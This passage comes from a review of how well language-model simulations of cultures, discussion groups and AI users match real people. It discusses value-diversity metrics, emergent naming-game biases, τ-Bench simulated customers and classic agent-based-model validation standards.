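However, Atif and colleagues compared these 82 personas with the full sample, not with the same 82 people with their details included. The smaller group covered all combinations of values evenly, so it probably contained fewer moderates, who were the hardest to portray, and this may explain some of the gain. Gemma's gain of about 7 points could also be chance, since the standard error with 82 personas is about 5 points. Even if the whole gain is real, developers would have to remove the details that tie a persona to a particular society to get it.

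### Variety between cultures

Faithfulness concerns one agent at a time, while a multicultural society also needs its members to differ from each other. Xu and colleagues measure this with value diversity, the average distance between the members of a group. For two agents with answers *x* and *y*, the distance on a scale from 0 to 100 is

distance = 100 × √(Σ (*xₖ* − *yₖ*)²) / √(Σ *Δₖ*²)

where *k* runs over the survey questions and *Δₖ* is the largest possible difference on question *k*. Suppose two agents answer three questions, each with four options. One answers 1, 2, 4 and the other 2, 2, 2. The squared differences are 1, 0 and 4, and the largest possible ones are 9 each, so the distance is 100 × √5/√27, or 43.

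Xu and colleagues used 223 World Values Survey questions and 19 cultures, five of which made up the groups in the main test. The most varied group, Gemini 2.5 Pro's, scored 36.12 for variety, below the human score of 44.07. Newer models didn't reliably score higher. GPT-5.4 scored 25.06, less than GPT-5 mini (31.43), and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28.44.

The human score uses only each country's most common answer, though, so it doesn't describe people. If 51% of one country and 49% of another say "yes" to a yes-or-no question, this method puts the two countries as far apart as possible. If the shares are 51% and 95%, it treats the countries as identical.

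The method seems to exaggerate the differences overall. Khan and colleagues reported a standard deviation between countries of 0.114, which implies a typical difference between two countries' averages of about 0.114 × √2, or 16 points on a 100-point scale. Khan and colleagues used different questions and countries, and Xu and colleagues chose five countries that differ a lot, but 44 points is still far higher.

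The prompt also asked each agent to answer according to "typical cultural values", so the study compares a model's version of the typical Brazilian or Nigerian with the most common answer in that country. It can't show whether a simulated group has less variety than a group of five real people would, because that also depends on the variety within each country. Models seem to lose much of that variety in post-training.

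Across the 18 models, diversity was almost uncorrelated with alignment (−0.12). Alignment here means the similarity between each agent's answers and its own country's. Grok 3's agents were close to their countries' answers but too similar to each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents differed more from each other but matched their countries less well, so some of the differences between them did not reflect differences between the countries. Agents that caricature their countries would also raise the diversity score. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.56 to 0.37, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible. Even so, researchers can't assume that well-aligned agents are varied enough.

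Assigning the five countries to different models helped only a little. Xu and colleagues scored all 1.89 million combinations, and the most diverse one beat the best single model by 1.65 points. Picking the best of so many combinations also favours lucky ones, because the answers contain random variation. When all five agents were supposed to be Chinese, they still differed from each other by 4.57 to 15.21 points, depending on the model.

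When agents saw each other's answers before giving their own, all six models tested this way lost diversity, by 1.27 points on average, and none recovered it over five rounds. This loss is small compared with the gap of at least 8 points that existed before the agents had any contact. The agents saw only numbers labeled with the name of a culture, so the test was more like reading poll results than having a discussion.

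In the final experiment, agents chose 4 of 13 public projects to fund. With Claude Opus 4.7, agents from the five countries with the most diverse values spread their votes over more kinds of projects than agents from the five with the least diverse values. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups consisted of different countries, so something other than diversity could explain the result.

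### How much real groups converge

In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) provide the human comparison missing from these studies. They put 2,788 Americans into 697 groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 controversial statements, some from the WVS, such as "Euthanasia can be justified." Participants first privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6. They then wrote short posts, chatted for four minutes with each of the other members in turn, and privately rated their agreement again.

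Seven language models then simulated the same groups. Each agent received a participant's demographic details, first rating, reasons for it and first post. Because the agents began with the right opinions, this test separates the effect of interaction from the failure that Atif and colleagues found at the start. The simulated groups converged much more than the human ones, and their members were too sensitive to each other's opinions. The excess convergence therefore comes from the simulator, at least for Americans who talk to strangers for half an hour.

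Small errors of this kind can compound. Suppose that in every round each member moves a fraction *w* of the way towards the group's average. The average stays the same, but after *t* rounds the standard deviation is (1 − *w*)*ᵗ* of what it was. If *w* is 0.05 for people and 0.15 for agents, people keep 95% of their spread after one round and agents keep 85%, which looks tolerable. After ten rounds, people keep about 60% and agents about 20%.

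Chuang and colleagues also trained three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 4B and Mistral 7B, on what participants had written. The trained models converged less, including on topics that weren't in their training data, though they still didn't change their opinions quite as people did. A developer would need similar recordings from other countries, because how readily people give way to a stranger, an elder or a majority may depend on culture.

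Simulations of online discussions show a milder version of the same error. *LLMs are Introvert* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated Reddit discussions of three events and compared them with what users had written. The simulated opinions became slightly more one-sided than the real ones and varied slightly less.

To find out why, the researchers gave 200 people and 200 agents stories about social slights, such as seeing photos of a party that a close friend hadn't invited them to. Both groups rated how angry, vengeful and forgiving they would be, among other reactions. The agents used less of the rating scale, and their answers to different questions were closely correlated, while people's were only loosely related. Among agents, the correlation between wanting to dominate the other person and wanting to hurt them reached 0.86. An agent that had taken offence therefore tended to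 react predictably, much like the personas that follow their profiles too closely in surveys.

Zhang and colleagues then redesigned the agents to interpret a situation, set a goal and weigh possible responses before acting. This about halved the error in the average opinion, from 0.108 to 0.052, but the error in the spread of opinions fell only from 0.087 to 0.082.

### Biases that appear only in groups

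Agents can also develop a shared preference that none of them had at the start. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied this with a naming game. Two agents picked at random from a group of 24 each choose a letter from a list. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent sees its last five rounds in the prompt but isn't told that it belongs to a group. Groups played by Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all settled on a single letter within about 15 rounds, while Llama 2 took longer.

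All the letters were equally good, but agents settled on some more often than others. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 70B began without a significant preference, picking M 50.8% of the time. A bias toward M appeared once agents had played some rounds. After failing to match twice, agents that had played M and then Q chose M next 84.8% of the time, while those that had played Q and then M chose Q next only 45.1% of the time. Agents therefore saw M more often in later rounds, which led still more of them to choose it.

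Flint Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always played the losing letter. The share of these agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2, and it depended on the letter as well as the model. In comparable human experiments, the share was about 25%.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may already have learned how such games end from their training data. They showed the rules to 14 models. Most recognised a coordination game and advised repeating a choice that had worked, and many predicted that everyone would converge.

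In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that the models they asked all assumed they were playing against one partner. If agents had stuck to the first letter that worked, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed. Llama 3.1 groups also sometimes abandoned an established letter without pressure from a minority, although the models advised keeping it.

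The reply is convincing about the bias, since no published study could have taught Llama 3.1 to prefer M to Q. It is less convincing about the convergence, which agents could have reached by applying a familiar rule. Under either explanation, though, the result wouldn't be evidence about people. A bias that differs from model to model is unlikely to be a human trait, and Flint Ashery and colleagues say they don't treat the agents as proxies for human participants.

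### The effect of group size

The number of agents can also change the result. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, repeated the game with pairs of socially loaded words and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B. An agent that remembers up to five rounds of a two-word game can have 1,365 different memories. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given each of these memories, so that they could simulate very large groups without running the model again.

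Individual GPT-4o agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but as the group grew, the share of runs that ended with everyone choosing "African" rose from 62.6% to 100%. Individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". For nearly every combination of model and word pair, the same word won every run once the group exceeded a certain size, which ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000.

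A larger simulation can therefore look more reliable without being more valid. Single GPT-4o and Phi-4 agents had nearly the same preferences between "his" and "her", but large groups of GPT-4o agents always agreed on "his" and large groups of Phi-4 agents on "her". A developer who ran only one of these models would get the same answer every time and might take it for a social norm.

The same could happen if simulated Nigerians had to agree on who should look after ageing parents. Testing each agent separately for bias wouldn't rule this out. However, the agents in these games had no personas and all ran on the same model, so the effect may be weaker in a society whose members start with different values.

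One way to look for such effects is to change one agent's values and see how far the change spreads. In *ValueFlow* (2026), Liu, Liu and Shen represent a discussion as a network of responses, with an arrow from each one to the later responses whose prompts included it. They can then separate how easily an agent is swayed from the effect of who sees whose responses. Atif and colleagues point out that the method assumes agents begin with stable values, which many of their own personas didn't express.

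### Reactions of real communities

A simulated society should also react to events as the real one does. For *HANDLE WITH CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) collected 9,947 comments by 207 Reddit communities on 2,166 news articles about Covid-19 from 2020. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrote one comment on each post. The prompt left out the community, named it, or gave its name and description and asked the model to reason about the community's values before commenting. GPT-5 labelled the attitude and tone of all the comments, and people accepted 96.6% of its labels in a check.

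Naming the community helped the models tell which communities were more negative on average and which differed most in tone, but it hardly helped them predict the reaction to a particular article. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the attitude right 63% of the time without the community's name and 62% with it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 59% to 63%.

Wen and colleagues describe the gains as largely collapsing at this level. For attitudes, that makes the models sound worse than they were, because even the most popular real comment matched the community's attitude only 68% of the time. Tone is stronger evidence of a problem, because Gemini 2.5 Pro learned how sarcastic to be overall but not which news would provoke sarcasm. When it didn't know the community, 37% of its comments were sarcastic, compared with about 22% of real ones. With the description and reasoning, its share fell to the correct 22%,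 but the share of comments whose tone matched any of the real ones also fell, from 36% to 31%.

The real comments were the most upvoted ones in English-speaking forums, so they represent what a community rewards more than what its members think. Naming the community didn't consistently help the models match even these comments. With the community named, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the tone of 79 communities better and 85 worse, and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 95 better and 75 worse. Wen and colleagues didn't try to explain which communities were matched worse, so a developer who wants to simulate one of them would have to check it separately.

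## Simulated users compared with real users of an AI

The most direct way to check a simulated-user test is to repeat it with real people and the same AI. Researchers have done this for AI agents in customer service, tutoring and writing.

### A shop assistant and customers from four countries

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, January 2026) used the retail tasks of τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves the customers of an online shop. A language model normally plays the customer. In one task, a customer has $1,131 of credit left on a card and an order that costs more than $1,160, and asks whether to split the payment, swap items or cancel. The agent succeeds only if the shop's database ends up exactly right and the customer has received all the information they asked for. GPT-4o was the agent throughout the study.

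Changing only the simulated customer shifted the agent's success rate on the 115 retail tasks by almost 9 percentage points. The rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched simulators between two versions of an assistant could mistake that difference for progress. Sonnet 4.5 may be better at playing the customer, or its training data may have included the benchmark's tasks.

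Seshadri and colleagues then had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do 18 of the same tasks. To choose the tasks, they ran each one five times with GPT-4o as the customer and picked three for each possible result, from no successes to five. The agent's success rate with simulated customers therefore averaged 50%. With American participants, who each did four tasks, it was 45.2%.

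The two averages are close, but they hide larger errors in opposite directions. To measure these, the researchers adapted expected calibration error, which normally shows how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ *wᵢ* |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|

Here *hᵢ* is the success rate with people on tasks of difficulty level *i*, *sᵢ* is the rate with simulated users, and *wᵢ* is the share of human conversations at that level. Two of the levels, weighted equally, illustrate the calculation. On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 0% of the time with simulated customers and 30.8% with Americans. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans. The average success rates are 30% with simulated customers and 34.9% with Americans, only 4.9 points apart, but the calibration error is (30.8 + 21.0)/2, or 25.9 points.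 Over all six levels, the error for Americans was 15.1 points.

Some of this error comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time in the long run will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and the task would then count as a 0% task. A second round of simulation would also produce some successes on the "hardest" tasks, so even a perfect simulator would show some calibration error. The sorting can't explain the differences between groups of participants, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results.

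| Participants | Success with people | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

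The gap in success between speakers of the two American dialects was statistically significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It grew to almost 19 points among people aged 55 and over, though only 22 of them spoke African American Vernacular English. All the Standard American English speakers were White and all the others were Black, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between these groups.

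The differences in success between countries were not significant, and the calibration errors don't support ranking the countries either. Each country had about 40 participants with four tasks each, which gives about 27 conversations per difficulty level, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of almost 10 percentage points. The study provides better evidence of differences within a country than between countries: a simulator that looks adequate for "Americans" can still be much worse for one group of Americans than for another.

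Seshadri and colleagues also tried giving each simulated customer a typical local first name and a city, such as Mumbai. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria. Some of these shifts may be noise, because the researchers re-sorted the tasks into difficulty levels after each change. Still, a developer who tested this prompt only for India would have been wrong to assume that it also helped for Kenya.

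### Customers who are too easy to serve

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, first published in March 2026) reports a larger comparison. It used all 165 τ-Bench tasks, including 50 for an airline, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The customers were 31 language models and 451 people living in the United States.

The simulated customers were more polite than real ones and wrote more. GPT-4o used a word such as "please" or "sorry" in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. The simulated customers also volunteered information and answered questions more fully. In one retail task, the agent asked a person returning an air purifier for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number. The person typed only the name and postcode, and needed eight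 turns to finish. GPT-4o answered the same request in full sentences, wrote that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

Simulated customers showed little of the frustration that real customers did. When the agent opened the wrong booking in an airline task, the real customer replied "Wrong reservation" twice, while the customer simulated by GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do. Zhou and colleagues measured such reactions by counting certain words in all of a customer's messages, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. Their figures therefore show that simulated customers complain less overall, but not exactly how they respond to errors.

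The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. This is plausible, though they didn't vary the simulators' habits one at a time to see which raised the success rate. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or write like people than it did with real people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions, not to realism.

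The true gap may be larger, because GPT-5 screened the human conversations and removed those in which participants hadn't played their role well enough or had answered the survey carelessly. Some real customers also ignore instructions or give confusing details, and they still expect help.

On calibration error, though, some simulators' task outcomes were about as close to people's as those of separate groups of people were to each other. Separate groups of participants differed by 8.1 points, while GPT-4o differed from people by 9.6 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 8.1. Zhou and colleagues based each task's difficulty on the average result across all the simulators, which reduces the sorting problem in Seshadri and colleagues' study.

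But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's conversations were not realistic. Zhou and colleagues combined four measures of conversation with task outcomes and survey ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, the best simulator (DeepSeek-V3.1) scored 76.0, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.3. An agent can complete as many orders with simulated customers as with real ones, even if the simulated customers behave differently. In a cultural test, good advice partly depends on how the user raises a problem, so a matching success rate would be weak evidence that the simulated users are realistic.

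Newer models weren't reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 on the index, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7. In a small trial, the researchers told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite but far too uncertain, and its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Task success and satisfaction

After each conversation, participants rated the agent in a survey. GPT-5.1 gave more generous ratings than people did. On a three-answer question about whether the agent seemed human-like, its ratings were on average 1.11 steps more positive. It was also more willing to use the agent again, but slightly less likely to consider the task complete. This leniency is a bigger problem for cultural alignment than inflated success rates are, because a developer can't check advice to an eldest child against a database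 and would have to rely on ratings.

Even in customer service, the automatic database check was a poor predictor of whether participants thought the task had succeeded. They considered it successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed.

Both studies therefore provide little evidence about how well an AI fits its users' values. They measure whether an English-speaking customer's order or booking ends up correct, and people in Lagos and Ohio probably want much the same thing when they exchange a keyboard. A simulator could pass this test and still misjudge what Nigerians want from advice about their parents. If it failed because its messages were too polite, it might do better on values, although the same habits would probably make it too easy to please on those questions too.

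### Ranking assistants

Simulated users may still rank assistants correctly if they are equally generous to all of them. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable evidence for this in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 crowd workers got help with a mathematics problem or a document from one of nine assistants, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Phi-3 models. The workers rated the assistants from 1 to 10. The researchers then had GPT-4o play the users and, in a separate role, rate the resulting conversations.

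The researchers averaged the ratings for each assistant at each level of difficulty in tutoring and for each type of document in writing, which gave 27 averages per task. They then compared the human and simulated rankings. With a basic prompt, the rank correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. Adding a profile of the user raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. For tutoring, the best profile described how the user interacts, such as how long their messages are and how they give feedback. For writing, it also included the user's background knowledge, preferences and writing style. In tutoring, people's messages averaged 15.5 words, compared with 89.5 for the basic simulator and 23.5 for the simulator with a profile. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with $5 to $7 for a human one.

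The correlations for writing are less impressive than they look, because people rated all the assistants about equally except the two Phi-3 models. If those two came last for all three types of document, a simulator that put them last and otherwise ranked at random would have a correlation of about 0.52. The basic simulator's 0.55 is hardly better. The profiled simulator's 0.70 shows that it captured other differences in people's ratings, but not necessarily enough to choose between two good assistants.

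The profiles also came from the real conversations that the simulation was meant to reproduce. A developer preparing an assistant for Kenya would first need conversations with Kenyans, or would have to assume that other users' profiles fit them. A few profiles can't represent a country, because even people with the same assistant and topic often rated the interaction differently. In the writing task, the ratings of 41.9% of such pairs differed by more than one point.

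### Judgements on value-laden matters

No published trial seems to have had real members of several cultures and their simulated counterparts judge the same AI's answers to value-laden questions. Several studies include parts of such a trial.

*CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) comes closest to this comparison. Sixty people from 12 countries, including Nigeria, Egypt, India and Germany, and four language models labelled the same short examples of AI conduct. They answered "yes", "partially" or "no" to whether each example showed a particular fault, such as political bias, stereotyping or encouraging a delusion. In one example, an assistant rejects *usog*, a Filipino folk explanation of illness, as a medical cause, but helps the user record a visit alongside the symptoms in a log for a doctor. The labellers had to judge whether the assistant endorsed the belief by helping in this way.

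Claude Opus 4.5 agreed most with the majority label in each country, scoring 0.633 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.631. Ayad and colleagues report that the models' labels varied less between countries than people's did. Simulated survey respondents show the same flattening, though the models here acted as judges rather than as Filipino or Nigerian personas.

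The human labels are also an unreliable reference. Each country had only five raters, and agreement between two raters from the same country averaged just 0.280, ranging from 0.103 in France to 0.543 in Nigeria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the examples, all in English, and gave a reason for each possible label. Those reasons may have influenced the raters. It also wrote a different version of each example for each country, so some of the apparent difference between, for example, Pakistani and German standards may come from the texts.

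Tan and colleagues' conversations, such as the one about the hotel tea ceremony, are closer to the kind of help people want from an assistant, and the human raters came from the regions concerned. But no real user took part in the conversations, and the raters saw a special set in which the assistant had read the hidden notes on what could go wrong. The 18 ranked assistants didn't have those notes, so the raters' agreement with GPT-5 mini's grades may not hold for the weaker advice that those assistants gave.

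Other studies make only part of this comparison. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro play people from ten countries and judge whether 500 answers on public issues were appropriate. Some pairs of personas agreed on fewer than 70% of the answers. The researchers take this as a sign of cultural diversity, but caricatured personas would produce the same result. Yao and colleagues compared the values of real and simulated members of four Asian cultures, but not their opinions of an AI's answers.

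Ordinary ratings are a poor measure of whether an AI's answers fit people's values, which limits how well existing collections of human ratings could supply the human half of the missing trial. Yao and colleagues examined why people preferred one AI answer to another in PRISM, a collection of rated conversations, using only conversations about values or controversial topics. Just 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% accuracy. People didn't mention values steadily more often when the two answers differed more in the values they expressed. If real and simulated Nigerians gave the same advice the same score, both might simply have found it clear and useful. Researchers would have to ask both groups directly whether the advice fits their values.

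## Validation standards from agent-based modelling

Suppose a developer asks real and simulated Nigerians whether an AI's advice fits their values, and 62% of the real ones and 70% of the simulated ones say yes. Whether an 8-point gap is small enough depends on what the developer wants to conclude. Researchers who build agent-based models faced this problem for decades before language models could play the agents, and most of the standards they developed also apply to societies of language agents.

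### Accuracy for a stated purpose

*Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2012) distinguishes verification, which checks that the program does what its designers intended, from validation, which checks that the model is accurate enough for its intended use. A simulation fails verification if a bug gives every simulated Nigerian the same age. Even if the program works as intended, it may fail validation because the simulated Nigerians are much more religious than real ones.

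A model that serves several purposes needs a separate check for each. Sargent wants modellers to set the required accuracy before they start building the model or soon afterwards. Suppose simulated approval rates are never more than 8 points off. If the simulation gives one assistant 75% and another 55%, the first is more popular, because errors in opposite directions could reduce the 20-point gap by at most 16 points. But the developer can't conclude that at least 70% of Nigerians approve of the first assistant, since the true figure could be as low as 67%.

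A developer deciding whether to accept a simulation can reject a valid one, which Sargent calls the model builder's risk, or accept an invalid one, which is the model user's risk. Sargent stresses that the user's risk must stay small, but an ordinary significance test makes it large when there are few human participants. Suppose 60% of real people and 50% of simulated people approve of some advice. With 50 real participants, a test at the usual 5% level fails to detect this difference roughly 70% of the time, so the simulation passes. With 400 participants, the test fails to detect it about 2% of the time. A developer who recruits fewer people is therefore more likely to find the simulation valid.

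The developer can avoid this by setting an acceptable range in advance, such as 5 points either way, and accepting the simulation only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that range. With 50 participants, the interval extends about 14 points either way, so no simulation could pass.

The team that built a model often decides whether it is valid, but Sargent prefers to leave that decision to the people who will use the model's results or to an independent third party. A company that simulates Nigerians to test its own assistant has an obvious interest in that decision.

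### Different mechanisms with the same result

A simulation can reproduce a real pattern through a different mechanism from the one that caused it. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, people move house if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Neighbourhoods can become sharply segregated even if everyone would be content with 30% of neighbours like themselves. But real segregation can also come from white residents moving away or from banks refusing mortgages in Black neighbourhoods. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, point out that agent-based models can therefore show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern, but not that it produces the pattern in the real world.

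The same problem could affect a test of family advice. In an invented community, 80% of eldest children turn down jobs abroad to stay near their parents. Three mechanisms could produce this figure:

- Conviction: 80% believe that they should stay.
- Deference: 50% believe it, and 60% of the others give in to their elders.
- Imitation: 60% believe it, and half of the others copy their neighbours.

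| Mechanism | Stay | Privately favour staying | Stay if elders aren't involved | Stay if neighbours' choices are unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Deference | 80% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Imitation | 80% | 60% | 80% | 60% |

A simulation built on any of these mechanisms reproduces the 80% figure, but the best advice may depend on the mechanism. If deference is the cause, 30% of eldest children stay against their own judgement, and some of them might welcome help with talking to their elders. A simulation based on conviction includes no such children, so an assistant that never offered this help would still do well in it.

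To distinguish between possible mechanisms, ecologists use pattern-oriented modelling, which requires a model to reproduce several patterns at once, usually three to five, at different levels, such as the behaviour of individuals and the structure of the population. A wrong model can easily reproduce one pattern by accident, but seldom all of them. For example, Chuang and colleagues' simulated discussion groups began with the participants' real opinions but then converged too much, so checking only their starting opinions would have revealed no error.

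### Reproducing a result in another model

Modellers can also test a result by trying to reproduce it in a different model. In *Aligning Simulation Models*, Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) called this "docking", by analogy with spacecraft. They knew of only one earlier case.

Their target was Robert Axelrod's model of how culture spreads. The model is a grid of villages, each with a set of cultural attributes such as language or dress. There might be five attributes, each with 15 possible values. At each step, a randomly chosen village compares one random attribute with a neighbour's. If the two match, the village copies another attribute on which they differ. Neighbours that share four of the five attributes therefore influence each other 80% of the time, and neighbours that share none never do. The run ends when all neighbours are either identical or completely different, and the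 researchers count the cultural regions that remain.

Axtell and colleagues tried to reproduce Axelrod's results in Sugarscape, a much richer model whose agents move, eat, trade and fight. They switched off the extra behaviour and inserted Axelrod's rule. On a 10 × 10 grid, Axelrod's model ended with 20.0 regions on average and Sugarscape with 21.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a 20 × 20 grid, the averages were 16.25 and 9.23, and the difference was statistically significant.

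Axtell and colleagues had left one difference between the models because it seemed small. In Sugarscape, every agent acts once before any acts again, while Axelrod's model picks an agent at random each time. The researchers report that leaving this difference in place had consequences, and it may explain the gap.

Whether the docking succeeded depends on the standard. Axtell and colleagues required the two models' results to be statistically indistinguishable, but the results differed significantly on the larger grid. The models did meet the looser standard of showing the same ordering across grid sizes, since both ended with fewer regions on the 20 × 20 grid than on the 10 × 10 grid.

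For a simulated society, docking can mean repeating the study with another language model. Flint and colleagues' naming games fail this test, because large groups of GPT-4o agents always agreed on "his" and large groups of Phi-4 agents always agreed on "her". Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because different language models make many of the same errors. Axtell and colleagues didn't regard docking as a replacement for comparing a model with the real world.

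### Predicting data not used in fitting

A model with enough adjustable settings can match almost any data, so modellers test it on data they didn't use to build it. Sargent describes two versions of this test. In historical data validation, researchers build the model with part of the existing data and test it on the rest. In predictive validation, they use the model to make a forecast and then compare the forecast with what happens.

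The second version is stricter, because researchers who already have the test data can keep adjusting the model until it fits. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good persona prompts on the same survey questions, and chance shifts each prompt's measured error by about 2 points (one standard deviation). The best prompt will typically look almost 4 points better than average, but this advantage will disappear on new questions.

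Testing whether a language-model simulator can predict survey answers requires answers that people gave after its training data ended, as in Ashokkumar and colleagues' check of GPT-4. Holding back half of the World Values Survey isn't enough, because the simulator may have learned the held-back half in training.

### What published simulations check

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed how researchers validate simulations with language agents. They searched Scopus in March 2025, found 209 papers, and added others from reference lists. They kept 35 studies that aimed to simulate human social behaviour and had several agents influencing each other. They excluded silicon samples, such as the one by Argyle and colleagues, whose members answer separately, so the results apply only to interacting societies.

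Fifteen of the 35 studies relied entirely on subjective validation, and 22 used it as their main method. This category covers more than judgements of whether agents seem believable. Twelve studies used the judgement of researchers, crowd workers or language models as a main method, but 14 mainly argued that the outcome resembled a well-known social pattern, such as an echo chamber. (Some studies had more than one main method.) Arguing from such a resemblance is especially weak for language models, which may have learned about the pattern from the research that described it.

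Larooij and Törnberg also see progress, since about half of the studies included an objective comparison with outside evidence, which classical agent-based models often lacked. But such a comparison is useful only if it tests whether the simulation serves its purpose. A study of how a recommendation algorithm affects users, for instance, gains little from showing that the agents write like real users. Most of the studies ran their simulation only once. A single person classified all 35 studies, so someone else might have classified some borderline cases differently.

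One of the reviewed studies comes close to the classical standards. According to Larooij and Törnberg, Mou and colleagues compared a simulated Twitter with the real one on the stance of posts and the share that called for action, gave opinions or referred to third parties. They also checked the average attitude, the spread of attitudes and how attitudes changed over time, and ran conventional agent-based models for comparison. A simulation that made its users too alike would fail on the spread even if it got the average right.

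Comparisons with human data can also expose errors in agents that seem believable. Yang and colleagues simulated how early likes and dislikes on Reddit influence later ones. Earlier reactions swayed the agents more strongly than they sway people. A researcher who checked only whether the agents were swayed would have counted this as a success.

### Why language models may make validation harder

In a classical agent-based model, researchers write the agents' rules and can read them. Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models may worsen the old problems of agent-based modelling for three reasons. First, nobody can trace why a prompt produces a particular reply, and the same prompt can produce different replies. Second, the models misrepresent social groups, often through stereotypes. Third, they have no internal check on whether an output is correct, and they can behave erratically in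 situations unlike those in their training data.

The difficulty of tracing replies is the least worrying of these problems for a cultural test, because researchers can't trace a real person's answer to its causes either. They can deal with randomness by running the simulation many times. Unfamiliar situations are a bigger concern, because people have written little about how Nigerian families react to advice from an AI.

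However, repeated runs are expensive. Larooij and Törnberg estimate the cost of a 100-step run in which 100 agents each have 10 short interactions per step. At June 2025 prices, it was $5 with GPT-4.1 nano and $100 with GPT-4.1. Testing every combination of two settings with ten values each, ten times per combination, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 with GPT-4.1 nano. With GPT-4.1, it would cost $100,000, although Larooij and Törnberg give the figure as half a million dollars. Each further setting with ten values would multiply the cost by ten.

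### A persona's format can decide the outcome

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs and settings to see how its results change. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) applied it to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect in each of ten rounds. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, that agent gets 5 points and the other gets none.

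Ye and colleagues gave all the agents the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its own payoff, and changed only whether it was written as a paragraph, a descriptive bullet list or a table. With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the persona was a bullet list than when it was a paragraph. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the format changed cooperation by about 1 percentage point.

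An October follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), gives slightly different figures. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
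| Presentation of past rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph and 23.0% with the bullet list. Researchers could therefore report that strategic agents nearly always cooperate or that they mostly defect, depending on which of the two they used.

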